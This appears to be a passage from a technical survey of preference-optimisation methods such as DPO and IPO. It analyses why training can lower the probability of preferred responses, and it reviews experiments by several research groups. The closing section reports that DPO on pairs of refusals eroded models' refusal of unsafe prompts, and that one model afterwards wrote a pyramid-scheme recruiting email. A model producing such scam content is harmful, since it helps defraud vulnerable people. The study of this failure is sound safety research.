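Bareilles and colleagues consider the condition highly unlikely to hold for language models, because K has a row for every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ responses of 200 tokens. This argument overstates the difficulty for scores, since intensification affects only pairs that raters have compared, and each pair involves just two inequalities. For a dataset of 64,000 comparisons, at most 128,000 inequalities would need to hold. The number of possible responses does matter for fully pairwise monotonicity, which requires a separate inequality for every possible response w.

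A better reason for pessimism is that two responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues show that, for two responses with linear scores and a quadratic penalty, monotonicity holds for every dataset if and only if the two embeddings are identical or their inner product is no larger than the smaller of their squared lengths. If one embedding is twice as long as the other, the angle between them must be at least 60 degrees for monotonicity to hold. If the only feature is a response's word count, any two responses of different lengths violate the condition.

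They also drew random embeddings for up to 15 alternatives in up to 15 dimensions. Embeddings that guarantee monotonicity became much rarer as the alternatives outnumbered the dimensions. Random vectors are only a crude substitute for text, and a developer working with one dataset doesn't need a guarantee that holds for every dataset. Still, a language model has far more possible responses than parameters, which corresponds to the cases in the experiment where such embeddings were rarest.

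### A failure at the minimum

In the linear example with a = (1, 0), b = (2, 0) and c = (0, 1), the score of a falls even at the minimum of the loss, and graded verdicts show how the fall depends on their strength. Take the GBT loss for normally distributed verdicts, a single verdict of strength r in favour of a over b, and a penalty of half the sum of the squared weights. The margin of a over b is −w₁, where w₁ is the first weight, so the total loss is

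$$\tfrac12\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2) + \tfrac12\, w_1^2 + r\,w_1$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives w₁ = −r/2 and w₂ = 0. The score of a is therefore −r/2, which falls as the preference for a gets stronger.

| Strength r | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Margin of a over b | Probability of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
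| 4 | −2 | −4 | 0 | 2 | 0.12 |

This loss is strongly convex, so it has a single minimum and satisfies every premise of Theorems 2 and 3. The margin grows as the theorems guarantee, but the score of a falls. In the matrix K, the entry for a with itself is 0.5 and the entry for a with b is 1, so each extra unit of strength changes the score of a by 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

### Whether DPO has the required minimum

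Bareilles and colleagues do not examine whether DPO has a minimum like the one Theorem 1 assumes. Two arguments that are not in their paper suggest that DPO often has no such minimum without a penalty.

A larger margin always lowers the DPO loss, so if the model can increase all the margins without limit, the loss has no minimum. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that the ideal predictor likewise has an infinite margin wherever one response is certain to win. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observed the effect in a model with three possible responses. After 18,000 training steps on the dataset above, DPO had moved almost all the probability to a, whatever the strength of the KL penalty.

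Theorem 1 requires only a local minimum, but a flexible model's loss may not have one either. Where the gradient is zero, no small change in the parameters can raise one margin without lowering another. With billions of parameters and tens of thousands of comparisons, some small change probably raises all the margins at once. Conflicting verdicts on the same pair prevent this, as in the example with four raters, but most preference datasets record only one verdict per pair.

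Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues note that, for models with a separate score for each response, their monotonicity result holds without a penalty if scores may be infinite. This is little help with a language model, because developers stop training it while its margins are still finite, before it reaches the minimum to which the theorem applies.

The other argument concerns the Hessian. To predict the next token, a language model multiplies a vector h, computed from the preceding text, by an output matrix with one row per token. Adding the same vector v to every row adds v·h to every token's score. The softmax function cancels this shift, so the probabilities don't change and the loss is flat in that direction. If h has 4,096 numbers, there are 4,096 independent flat directions, so the Hessian cannot be positive definite anywhere. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues deal with a one-dimensional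 version of this in their proof that IPO has a unique solution, which shows that the probabilities are unique but not the scores behind them.

This argument applies only when a model uses separate matrices to read tokens in and to predict them. Some models use the same matrix for both, so shifting its rows also changes the input. But other flat directions remain. When a network applies two matrices in succession with nothing in between, as standard attention layers do, multiplying the first by an invertible matrix and the second by its inverse leaves the output unchanged.

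### What a small penalty repairs

Theorem 1 still applies if a developer adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. The total loss then grows without limit as the parameters grow, so a minimum exists for any positive λ. In the linear example with the Bradley–Terry loss, the margin of a over b at the minimum is about 3.4 for λ = 0.01 and 7.2 for λ = 0.0001. The corresponding scores of a are about −3.4 and −7.2, so the penalty does not prevent individual scores from becoming negative.

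A small λ also makes the first-order formula accurate only for very small changes. With λ = 0.0001 and no earlier data, the formula predicts that a comparison of full weight will raise the margin by 5,000, but the true increase is 7.2. The formula gets the sign right, but its estimate of the size is unreliable unless the comparison's weight is small compared with λ.

The penalty removes only some of the Hessian's flat directions. It adds upward curvature along those of the output matrix, because shifting every row changes the sum of squares. But rotating one attention matrix and undoing the rotation in the next changes neither the output nor the sum of squares, so those directions stay flat. Penalising the distance from the starting parameters would usually remove them.

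Theorem 1 does not really need this repair. The margin is constant along directions that change no probability, so the same proof works without them, provided that the loss curves upwards along the others. The singular Hessian is therefore a technical gap in the theorem. The missing minimum is more serious, because the theorem applies only if a minimum exists.

### A guarantee that needs no minimum

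Wills and colleagues prove a different kind of result, which applies at any point in training. They define accuracy as how often the model has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with its reference model. This accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most the square root of twice the excess loss, which is the model's expected loss minus the lowest that any predictor could achieve. An excess loss of 0.005 therefore limits the shortfall to 10 percentage points.

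This guarantee covers only the average comparison, so it does not rule out failures on particular pairs. It also concerns only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, and Wills and colleagues point out that both probabilities can fall while that ratio shifts in favour of the preferred response.

The excess loss may stay above zero however large the model is. If raters prefer response a to b 75% of the time and b to c 75% of the time, Bradley–Terry scores that match both figures imply that raters prefer a to c 90% of the time. If they actually prefer a to c only 75% of the time, no scores fit all three comparisons, even though the raters rank the responses consistently.

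### Guarantees by model and loss

The strongest results apply to simple models. Bareilles and colleagues prove fully pairwise monotonicity for GBT models with a separate score for each response. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues prove individual-score monotonicity for linear models with what they call diffusion embeddings, which include sorting responses into separate categories. A lemma that Bareilles and colleagues use for separate scores also applies to diffusion embeddings. Combining the two papers therefore extends the guarantee for these embeddings from scores to probabilities, although neither paper states this.

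In the table, the GBT family includes Bradley–Terry. Unless otherwise noted, each change either adds an unequivocal comparison or, on a continuous scale, intensifies one.

| Model and loss | Pairwise | Individual-score | Individual-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, GBT loss, quadratic penalty | holds | holds | holds |
| Linear scores with diffusion embeddings, GBT loss, quadratic penalty | holds | holds | holds |
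| Linear scores with other embeddings, GBT loss, quadratic penalty | holds | can fail | can fail |
| Neural network, DPO or GBT loss, minimum with positive definite Hessian | holds for small changes | holds for small intensifications if K is strictly max-diagonally dominant | no general guarantee |
| Neural network, DPO or GBT loss, global minimum | holds | can fail | can fail |
| DPO without a penalty, model able to make every margin arbitrarily large | no minimum | no minimum | no minimum |
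| SLiC, added vote, unique global minimum | holds | can fail | can fail |
| IPO, added vote | can fail | can fail | can fail |
| IPO with separate scores, more raters prefer y, fixed sampling | holds | holds | holds |

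## Why gradient training can lower the probability of the preferred response

Developers usually stop DPO training before the loss reaches a minimum, if it has one, so the probability of a preferred response depends on the individual gradient steps. A small step is much easier to analyse than a whole training run, and four groups have used such an analysis to explain why preferred responses become less likely.

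### One gradient step

For a comparison in which y is preferred to z, let g_y and g_z be the gradients of their scores with respect to the model's parameters. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, whose gradient is g_y − g_z.

1. A gradient step of size η moves the parameters by ηα(g_y − g_z), where α = −ℓ′(m) is positive if a larger margin lowers the loss.
2. A small movement changes a score by approximately the inner product of the movement and that score's gradient.
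3. The two scores therefore change by

$$\Delta s(y) \approx \eta\alpha\,\big(\|g_y\|^2 - g_y \cdot g_z\big), \qquad \Delta s(z) \approx \eta\alpha\,\big(g_y \cdot g_z - \|g_z\|^2\big)$$

The score of y falls when the inner product g_y · g_z exceeds the squared norm of g_y. The formulas are the same as those for the minimum of the loss in the previous section, with plain inner products in place of the matrix K. In the linear example with a = (1, 0) and b = (2, 0), the gradient of each score is the embedding itself. The score of a falls because the inner product is 2 and the squared norm of a is only 1.

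y's score falls only if the cosine of the angle between g_y and g_z exceeds ‖g_y‖/‖g_z‖, because their inner product is the product of their lengths and this cosine. Similarity alone is therefore not enough, and gradients of equal length never meet the condition. If g_y is longer, the risk is instead that z's score rises.

Bareilles and colleagues state these conditions in their Theorem 5. It holds at any parameter values, without assuming a minimum, but it covers only one small step on one comparison with no penalty in the loss. It gives a sufficient condition for each of three properties:

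| Property of the step | Condition |
|---|---|
| Pairwise monotonicity | g_y ≠ g_z |
| Individual-score monotonicity | (g_y − g_z) · g_y > 0 |
| Fully pairwise monotonicity | (g_y − g_z) · (g_y − g_w) > 0 for every w other than y |

The last row of the printed theorem covers "every w other than z", which includes w = y. The second bracket is zero when w = y, so no model could meet the condition. The paper's definition of the property correctly excludes y.

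The theorem has no separate condition for probabilities, but one can be derived. With a softmax, the gradient of log π(y) is g_y minus the average gradient of all responses, weighted by their probabilities. The probability of y rises if this difference has a positive inner product with g_y − g_z. In the earlier example with a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (3, 0), the average is (4/3, 0) and the inner product is −1/3, so a became less likely even though its score rose.

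### Gradient entanglement

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng et al., 2024) derives the same condition directly for log-probabilities, where g_y and g_z are the gradients of log π(y) and log π(z). For the DPO score β log(π/π_ref), the two conditions are identical because the reference model is fixed and β multiplies both gradients.

The effect is called gradient entanglement because the change in each response's log-probability depends on the other response's gradient. The two log-probabilities can rise or fall together. On the same dataset of Reddit summaries, both rose overall during training for Mistral 7B and fell for Llama-3 8B. A rise in both is a problem if the rejected responses are unsafe.

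They often found that the rejected response had the larger gradient, which makes the probabilities of both responses more likely to fall. One likely reason is that unlikely tokens have larger gradients. A token's logit is the number the model gives it before the softmax, and the slope of the token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This slope is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99 and 0.9 for one with probability 0.1.

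Yuan and colleagues find that shared tokens make the inner product large. They analyse two responses that differ in one word, such as "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the same sentence with "negative". The words before the difference have the same context in both responses, so the upward and downward pushes on their probability cancel. Training changes the probability of the differing word as intended, but it can make the words after it less likely in the preferred response.

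Suppose the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "positive" and 0.6 after "negative", with a single alternative token in each case. Training on the preferred response pushes the logit of "sentiment" up by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and training on the rejected response pushes it down by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The formula of Yuan and colleagues in effect applies both pushes to the same logits, so the logit of "sentiment" falls by 0.3 and that of the alternative rises by 0.3. For a small step, the log-probability of "sentiment" after "positive" falls by 0.06 times the step size. If "positive" and "negative" started out equally likely, the log-probability of "positive" rises by the full step size, so seventeen shared words like "sentiment" would outweigh that gain.

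This result assumes that the shared words are at least as likely after the preferred word as after the rejected one. If they are more likely after the rejected word, the same formula predicts that their probability will increase.

Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The preferred response became more likely when it was a single word. It became less likely when shared words followed the label, and the fall was larger when there were more shared words. But the gradient condition held in their measurements of the runs with shared words, so it did not predict those falls. They suggest the first-order approximation was too loose. The mismatch may also have arisen because the condition applies to one pair at a time, while each training run included many pairs that moved the same parameters.

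### Single-token responses

Razin and colleagues found large falls in the preferred response's probability even when they trained on one prompt with single-token responses, so shared words cannot be the whole explanation. Yuan and colleagues prove that such falls should not happen if training changes only the model's output matrix and starts from equal probabilities for the plausible tokens. The two results are compatible because Razin and colleagues also trained the rest of the network.

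The logit of a token v is the inner product W_v · h, where W_v is the token's row in the output matrix and h is the hidden embedding, the vector that the network computes from the preceding text. Razin and colleagues treat h as a free parameter. This ignores the network's architecture, but makes the effect of a step easy to calculate. If c is the size of the push, one step does two things:

1. It adds c·h to W_y and subtracts c·h from W_z. This raises the logit of y by c‖h‖² and lowers that of z by the same amount.
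2. It adds c(W_y − W_z) to h. This changes the logit of every token v by c W_v · (W_y − W_z).

The change in the output matrix always makes y more likely, but the change in h may not. Suppose the preferred token is "No", with row (−1, 0), the rejected token is "Never", with row (−2, 0), and the only other token is "Yes", with row (1, 0). The first number can be read as a measure of agreement. Then W_y − W_z is (1, 0), so the step moves h towards agreement.

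If h starts at zero, all three tokens have a probability of one third and the output matrix does not change. A push of 0.5 changes the logits of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −0.5, −1 and +0.5 respectively. The probability of "No" falls to 0.23 and that of "Never" to 0.14, while that of "Yes" rises to 0.63. The update makes "No" more likely than "Never", but it does so by moving probability from both to "Yes".

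In Razin and colleagues' theorem, the fall in the preferred response's probability depends on two quantities. One is the inner product W_y · W_z, which is large when the model represents tokens y and z similarly. The other is the average alignment of the remaining tokens with W_y − W_z, with more likely tokens weighted more heavily.

Among the tokens other than y and z, those whose rows align best with W_y − W_z gain the most. Subtracting W_z removes much of what y and z have in common, so the difference often has a large component orthogonal to W_y. The tokens that gain the most therefore need not resemble the preferred token, and in the example the top gainer means the opposite.

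For longer responses, the general rule is that the log-probability of a response w changes by approximately

$$c\;\nabla \log \pi(w) \cdot \big[\nabla \log \pi(y) - \nabla \log \pi(z)\big]$$

Razin and colleagues derive a version of this rule in terms of hidden embeddings, but they say it is difficult to describe in general which kinds of response it favours. A developer can use it to check whether a particular harmful response will become more likely, but not to list all the responses that will.

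### The CHES score

A longer response has one hidden embedding for each token the model predicts. Razin and colleagues use these embeddings to define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score of a preference pair:

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y,z) = \Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{|y|} h_{x,y_{<k}},\; \sum_{k'=1}^{|z|} h_{x,z_{<k'}} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k=1}^{|y|} h_{x,y_{<k}} \Big\|^2$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in y, and the vector with subscript x, y_{<k} is the hidden embedding after the prompt and the first k − 1 tokens of y. The angle brackets denote an inner product. When the score is higher, the model represents the two responses more similarly, and the theory predicts a larger fall in the probability of y.

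The formula has the same form as the gradient condition, an inner product minus a squared norm, with sums of hidden embeddings in place of gradients. The connection is closer than that. Looking only at the gradients with respect to the output matrix, we can write their inner product as

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{k'} a_{k,k'}\, \big\langle h_{x,y_{<k}},\, h_{x,z_{<k'}} \big\rangle, \qquad a_{k,k'} = (e_{y_k} - p_k)\cdot(e_{z_{k'}} - p'_{k'})$$

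where e is a vector with a 1 for the actual token and zeros elsewhere, and p_k and p′_{k′} are the model's next-token probabilities at the two positions. The squared norm of y's gradient has the same form, with y in both places. Each coefficient lies between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that most coefficients were positive in the models and datasets they examined, so they set all of them to one, which gives the CHES score.

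The score takes little compute because it needs only the model's embeddings of the two responses, not gradients. In the paper's experiments, it also identified the pairs that caused displacement much better than edit distance did.

The simplification discards the rows of the output matrix, which distinguish a preference for "No" over "Never" from a preference for "Yes" over "No". If y and z are both single tokens, they have the same hidden embedding, so the CHES score is zero for every such pair, including these two.

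The score also depends heavily on response length. Razin and colleagues report that over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset. In the extreme case, if every hidden embedding were the same unit vector, the score would be |y||z| − |y|². That is 5,000 if the preferred response has 100 tokens and the rejected one 150, and −7,500 if the lengths are swapped. To filter data, Razin and colleagues use a length-normalised version, which divides the inner product by |y||z| and the squared norm by |y|². With identical unit embeddings, the normalised score is zero for any lengths.

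Both versions consider one pair in isolation. Razin and colleagues also analyse training on several pairs and show that another pair can lower the probability of y. This happens if y is the rejected response in the other pair, but it can also happen when that pair's responses are quite different from y and z.

### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) start with how training lowers the probability of the rejected response. They consider a single next-token choice and ask which other tokens gain probability when training reduces the probability of one token.

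Suppose a model gives four tokens A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, and training lowers D's probability. A unit step on the logits adds each token's probability to its logit and also subtracts 1 from D's logit, so the four logits change by +0.70, +0.20, +0.08 and −0.98. The table shows the probabilities after this step and after two other steps of the same size.

| | A | B | C | D |
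|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Push against D | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| Push against A | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Push for B and against D | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.006 |

Training against D lowers its probability by less than 0.02, but A's probability rises by 0.11. Most of that increase comes from B and C, which training did not target. Their logits also rise, but A's rises much more, so their probabilities fall. For a small step, the probability of a token other than D rises only if it exceeds the sum of all the squared probabilities minus D's probability. The threshold here is 0.52, and only A's probability is above it.

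Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that the token being pushed down always loses probability and that the most likely of the other tokens always gains. The remaining tokens tend to lose probability if the distribution is sharply peaked or if the token being pushed down was already unlikely. When training pushes down A, which the model favours, all the other tokens gain.

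DPO also pushes the preferred response up. If the preferred and rejected tokens are alternatives at the same point in the text, the two pushes cancel the squeezing effect:

1. The push for B adds 1 to B's logit and subtracts each token's probability from its logit.
2. The push against D subtracts 1 from D's logit and adds each token's probability to its logit.
3. The probabilities cancel, so B's logit rises by 1, D's falls by 1, and the others stay the same.

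In the last row of the table, B's probability has doubled and the ratio of A to C is still 8.75. If training can adjust the logits freely, B's probability rises regardless of the starting probabilities. This does not apply to the "No" over "Never" example, because a change in h moves all the logits together.

Once the responses diverge, the two pushes act in different contexts, because the model predicts each token of y from the earlier tokens of y and each token of z from the earlier tokens of z. The probabilities in the two contexts generally differ, so the terms in steps 1 and 2 no longer cancel. This happens, for example, with the shared words after "positive" and "negative".

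The squeeze can then spread to the preferred response through the model's shared parameters. Suppose B is a token of y, and one token of z produces a push like the one against D, in a context so similar to B's that the push carries over in full. For a small step, the push for B raises B's log-probability by 1.14 times the step size, while the push from z lowers it by 0.32 times the step size. If nothing else affected B's log-probability, four such tokens in z would be enough to lower it overall.

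Ren and Sutherland examined where the lost probability went in a DPO run on responses that the model had not generated. All the fixed responses they tracked became less likely. At each position in the preferred response, they also recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. The model was concentrating probability on its most likely tokens, which need not form a good answer, and this may make repetitive text more common.

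This supports the explanation, but the proof covers a much simpler case, logistic regression with fixed features and only a downward push. Ren and Sutherland leave the interaction between the two pushes to future work.

### The 3D-properties

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) analyse DPO's loss as a function of the probabilities π(y) and π(z). They name three effects: a drastic drop in the probability of rejected responses, degradation into merely suppressing those responses, and dispersion of probability to responses outside the data.

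Yan and colleagues derive the drop and the degradation from the slopes of the loss. The slope with respect to π(z) is π(y)/π(z) times as steep as the slope with respect to π(y), with the opposite sign. If π(y) = 0.4 and π(z) = 0.0004, it is 1,000 times as steep. If β is below 1, the slope for z goes to infinity and the slope for y goes to zero as π(z) approaches zero. They conclude that DPO gradually loses its ability to improve the preferred response.

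That conclusion does not follow, because training adjusts the model's parameters, not its probabilities directly. With a softmax, a small change in the logits changes a token's probability in proportion to that probability, which cancels the 1/π(z) in the slope. The slopes with respect to log-probabilities are equal and opposite throughout training, as in the DPO gradient in the first section. In the example, with β = 0.1 and a reference model that assigns both responses the same probability, each slope has a size of 0.033.

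During long training, DPO keeps pushing against a rejected response long after the model has almost stopped producing it. In the calculation, the slopes had a size of 0.05 when both responses had a probability of 0.4, and dividing the probability of z by 1,000 reduced them only to 0.033. The squeezing effect is also strongest for unlikely tokens.

Yan and colleagues also trained a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The preferred responses became more likely at first, but later became less likely as the two unseen responses gained probability. The effect was relatively mild when the preferred and rejected responses both started at a probability of 0.12, which represented on-policy data. A starting probability of 0.02 represented responses from other sources.

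Each response in this network is one choice from a single softmax, so the squeezing effect should cancel. The later decline must come from the weights that the responses and prompts share, as Razin and colleagues describe.

### Where the accounts agree and disagree

| Account | Similar pairs | Off-policy data | Long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient condition | y can fall if the gradients align and z's is longer | no direct prediction | covers one step only |
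| Razin and colleagues | larger falls if hidden embeddings are similar | no separate effect, since only the embeddings matter | covers the rate of change at one moment |
| Squeezing effect | cancels where both responses face the same choice, but not after they diverge | worse, because z is often unlikely from the start | worse, because z becomes ever less likely |
| 3D-properties | y tends to fall along with z | worse, because z starts closer to zero | y rises at first and then falls |

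Off-policy data here means responses that the model did not generate. The gradient condition has no term for where a response came from, but an unlikely rejected response tends to have a longer gradient, which makes the probability of y more likely to fall. This agrees with the squeezing effect and the 3D-properties. Ren and Sutherland also predict that longer fine-tuning before DPO will strengthen the later squeeze by making the model's distribution more peaked, and this is what they observed.

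The accounts differ most clearly on pairs that are both on-policy and similar, such as two refusals from the same model. The squeezing effect should be mild for these pairs, because the model assigns both responses high probability. The theory of Razin and colleagues predicts a large fall in the preferred response's probability, because the responses have similar hidden embeddings. Their refusal experiments used many such pairs, and the models refused less often after training. Generating the responses with the model itself is therefore not enough to prevent displacement.

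They also differ on where the lost probability goes. Yan and colleagues expect it to disperse randomly, but their derivation contains no term for unseen responses. Ren and Sutherland expect it to go to tokens the model already favours, while Razin and colleagues expect it to go to tokens aligned with the difference between y and z. Both mechanisms can operate in the same run. The single-token experiments separate them, because the squeeze towards already favoured tokens cancels when y and z are alternatives at the same point. When training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" raises the probability of "Yes", the likely cause is how the model represents the three words.

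## What experiments have measured

If the analysis of single gradient steps is right, a step should be able to raise or lower the score of either response in a pair. Bareilles and colleagues tested this on six Llama models, the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B (8, 3 and 1 billion parameters). The base models have only learned to predict text, while Meta also trained the instruct versions to follow instructions. They ran DPO on UltraFeedback and recorded the scores of the preferred and rejected responses before and after each gradient step.

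If every step worked as developers expect, the curve for preferred responses in Bareilles and colleagues' figure would stay above zero and the curve for rejected responses would stay below it. Instead, both kinds of score rise at some steps and fall at others. The base models came closer to the expected pattern than the instruct models, though the researchers call this observation far from robust.

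The plotted scores presumably omit the term β log Z(x), which is infeasible to compute, so any fall in a preferred response's score means the response became less likely.

The figure shows that violations occur in ordinary DPO training, but not how often. Bareilles and colleagues did not count the steps that lowered a preferred response's score, or examine which responses gained probability or what the trained models wrote, so the figure can't be used to estimate a rate of harm. It also doesn't isolate the effect of one comparison, because each step in DPO training usually uses a batch of pairs.

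### One prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues avoided that difficulty by training on a single pair. Each prompt contains one of 1,000 statements that test whether a model believes the ends justify the means, and the model answers in one word whether it would say such a thing. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on one-word answers, using words like "No" and "Never" for statements that express this belief and words like "Yes" and "Sure" for the rest.

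They then ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt with one preference pair, such as "No" preferred to "Never". They did this separately for ten prompts and kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step, so unstable optimisation cannot explain the results. At least five runs met this condition in every setting.

| Model | Pair | Largest fall in the preferred word | Change from start to step 100 | Words of different meaning that gained |
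|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | +0.18 | none |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | no clear gain | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.77 | +0.71 | none |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | +0.84 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | no clear gain | none |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | +0.86 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

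The figures are averages over runs. The third column, which Razin and colleagues emphasise, gives the largest fall between any two steps. The fourth column, from their appendix, compares the end of training with the start. In four of the six rows, the preferred word was more likely at the end. OLMo-1B's "Yes", for example, must have started near 0.09, and it rose to 0.96 before falling to 0.27.

These four rows therefore show no likelihood displacement over the full 100 steps. The falls during training still support Razin and colleagues' theory, which concerns the rate of change at one moment.

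Much of the lost probability went to other spellings of the same word. Language models treat "yes" in lower case and "Yes" with a space in front of it as separate tokens. When the probability of "Yes" dropped to 0.03 in Llama-3-8B, nearly all of it moved to lower-case forms of "yes", so a user would have noticed little change except in capitalization.

The clearest harmful case is OLMo-1B trained to prefer "No" over "Never". After five steps, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average and was among the three biggest gainers in all eight stable runs. By step 25, however, "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90, and no form of "yes" was among the top three in any run. But developers usually pass over the data only a few times, so a model may never get the extra steps on the same pair that corrected the error here.

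The effect was much weaker in the other two models. With Gemma-2B, "Yeah" was among the top gainers in one of ten runs, rising by 0.13, and "yes" was in two, rising by 0.004. With Llama-3-8B, "Maybe", "No" and "Never" each reached the top three in one of five runs.

Razin and colleagues also ran the experiment without the initial fine-tuning. OLMo-1B and Llama-3-8B then shifted probability only to words of similar meaning, but Gemma-2B still moved towards "Yes" when trained to prefer "No" over "Never". Probabilities could also change erratically during training. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.99 to almost zero as a form of "certain" replaced it, then recovered completely by step 100.

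OLMo-1B behaved much the same with IPO as with DPO. The probability of "Yes" rose by 0.50 by step 25, but by step 100 a form of "no" had replaced it. The probability of Gemma-2B's preferred words fell by at most 0.03. Razin and colleagues lowered the learning rate tenfold for IPO to keep training stable, so the smaller drops aren't evidence that IPO is safer.

They also tested their explanation for shifts to words of opposite meaning. The component of W_y − W_z orthogonal to W_y was the larger part of the difference for all six pairs, but its relative size did not predict how severe the effect was. For "No" over "Never", this component was about 20 times the rest of the difference in Gemma-2B, where "Yes" barely gained, and only 1.4 times in OLMo-1B, where "Yes" gained most.

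### Which pairs cause the falls

For full-length responses, Razin and colleagues tested whether the CHES score, their measure of how similarly a model represents the two responses, identifies the pairs that cause the damage. Nearly a third of the coefficients they had set to one for simplicity were negative in the models they examined, so the score might not have worked.

They computed the score for 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs and picked five groups of 512 pairs, one with the lowest scores, one with the highest, and three centred on the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each group for one pass and measured the average change in the log-probability of that group's preferred responses. They then repeated the procedure with two other measures of similarity, the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings and edit distance, which is the number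 of changes needed to turn one response into the other. Earlier researchers had linked edit distance to displacement.

For every model, ranking the groups by CHES score matched ranking them by how much log-probability their preferred responses lost. Preferred responses lost the most in the group with the highest scores and gained log-probability in the group with the lowest. Razin and colleagues report similar findings on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of human preferences, and with IPO.

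Groups chosen by edit distance or by the last embeddings showed no such order. In almost all of them the preferred responses became more likely, which is also evidence that displacement isn't the normal outcome of a short DPO run. But each group provided only about 16 gradient steps, so the result is only weak evidence about longer training.

Response length may account for part of the result, because the score depends heavily on it. One of the highest-scoring pairs for Gemma-2B, about braiding hair, has 268 tokens in the preferred response and 564 in the rejected one. One of the lowest-scoring pairs for Llama-3-8B, a recipe for crab bisque, has 508 tokens in the preferred response and 16 in the rejected one. Razin and colleagues did not include the difference in length among the measures they compared, so we cannot determine from the experiment how much the hidden embeddings add beyond length.

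### Training a model to refuse

The experiment with the most direct bearing on safety used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues wanted DPO to make them refuse more. They built the preference pairs in four steps:

1. They took 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark for refusals, and set aside 15% of them for testing. That left about 370 for training.
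2. They had each model write two responses to every prompt, so the data were on-policy.
3. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and a refusal always beat a non-refusal.
4. When both responses had the same label, a small reward model called PairRM chose between them.

Because the models already refused so often, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. After one pass of DPO, the refusal rate on the 370 training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on the test prompts.

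One of the prompts asks for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama-3-8B-Instruct first produced two brief refusals, and the reward model rated one as better. After training on this pair and the others, Llama wrote the email.

The log-probability of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's preferred responses fell by 48.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 22.1 across the three training runs. For a response of 100 tokens, a fall of 48.1 is equivalent to multiplying each token's probability by 0.62. For Gemma-2B-IT, the log-probability of preferred responses fell by 59.2, with a standard deviation of 5.3.

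Razin and colleagues got similar results when they broke ties at random instead of using PairRM. This suggests that the fall in refusals wasn't caused by PairRM favouring softer refusals and so teaching the model to comply. They also trained separately on the pairs with two refusals and on the pairs with two non-refusals. Refusal rates fell in both cases, as they had on the full dataset. The run with only refusals is the most informative, because none of its pairs presented a compliant answer as the better one.

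Razin and colleagues trained fairly aggressively. They tried five learning rates and chose the largest that still lowered the loss over the pass, 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is 50 times the rate in their other DPO experiments. They do not report refusal rates for the lower learning rates, which might have done less damage. They also trained only on unsafe prompts, whereas a developer would normally mix such prompts into a much larger dataset.

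### Filtering and two alternatives

Razin and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the drop. The first kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tend to score lower than pairs with two of either, so this filter favours pairs in which the refusal is the preferred response.

The second was to add a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term to the DPO loss. This term raises the probability of the preferred response however the margin changes, and they tuned its weight to give the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. The third was to replace the pairs with "gold" pairs from SORRY-Bench, each consisting of a refusal and a non-refusal. The responses came from a variety of models and had been labelled by humans.

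| Training | Change in log-probability of preferred responses, Gemma-2B-IT | The same, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO, gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |
| DPO, filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose by more than with the SFT term |

All three prevented the drop. The results with IPO followed the same pattern, including a fall in log-probability after filtering.

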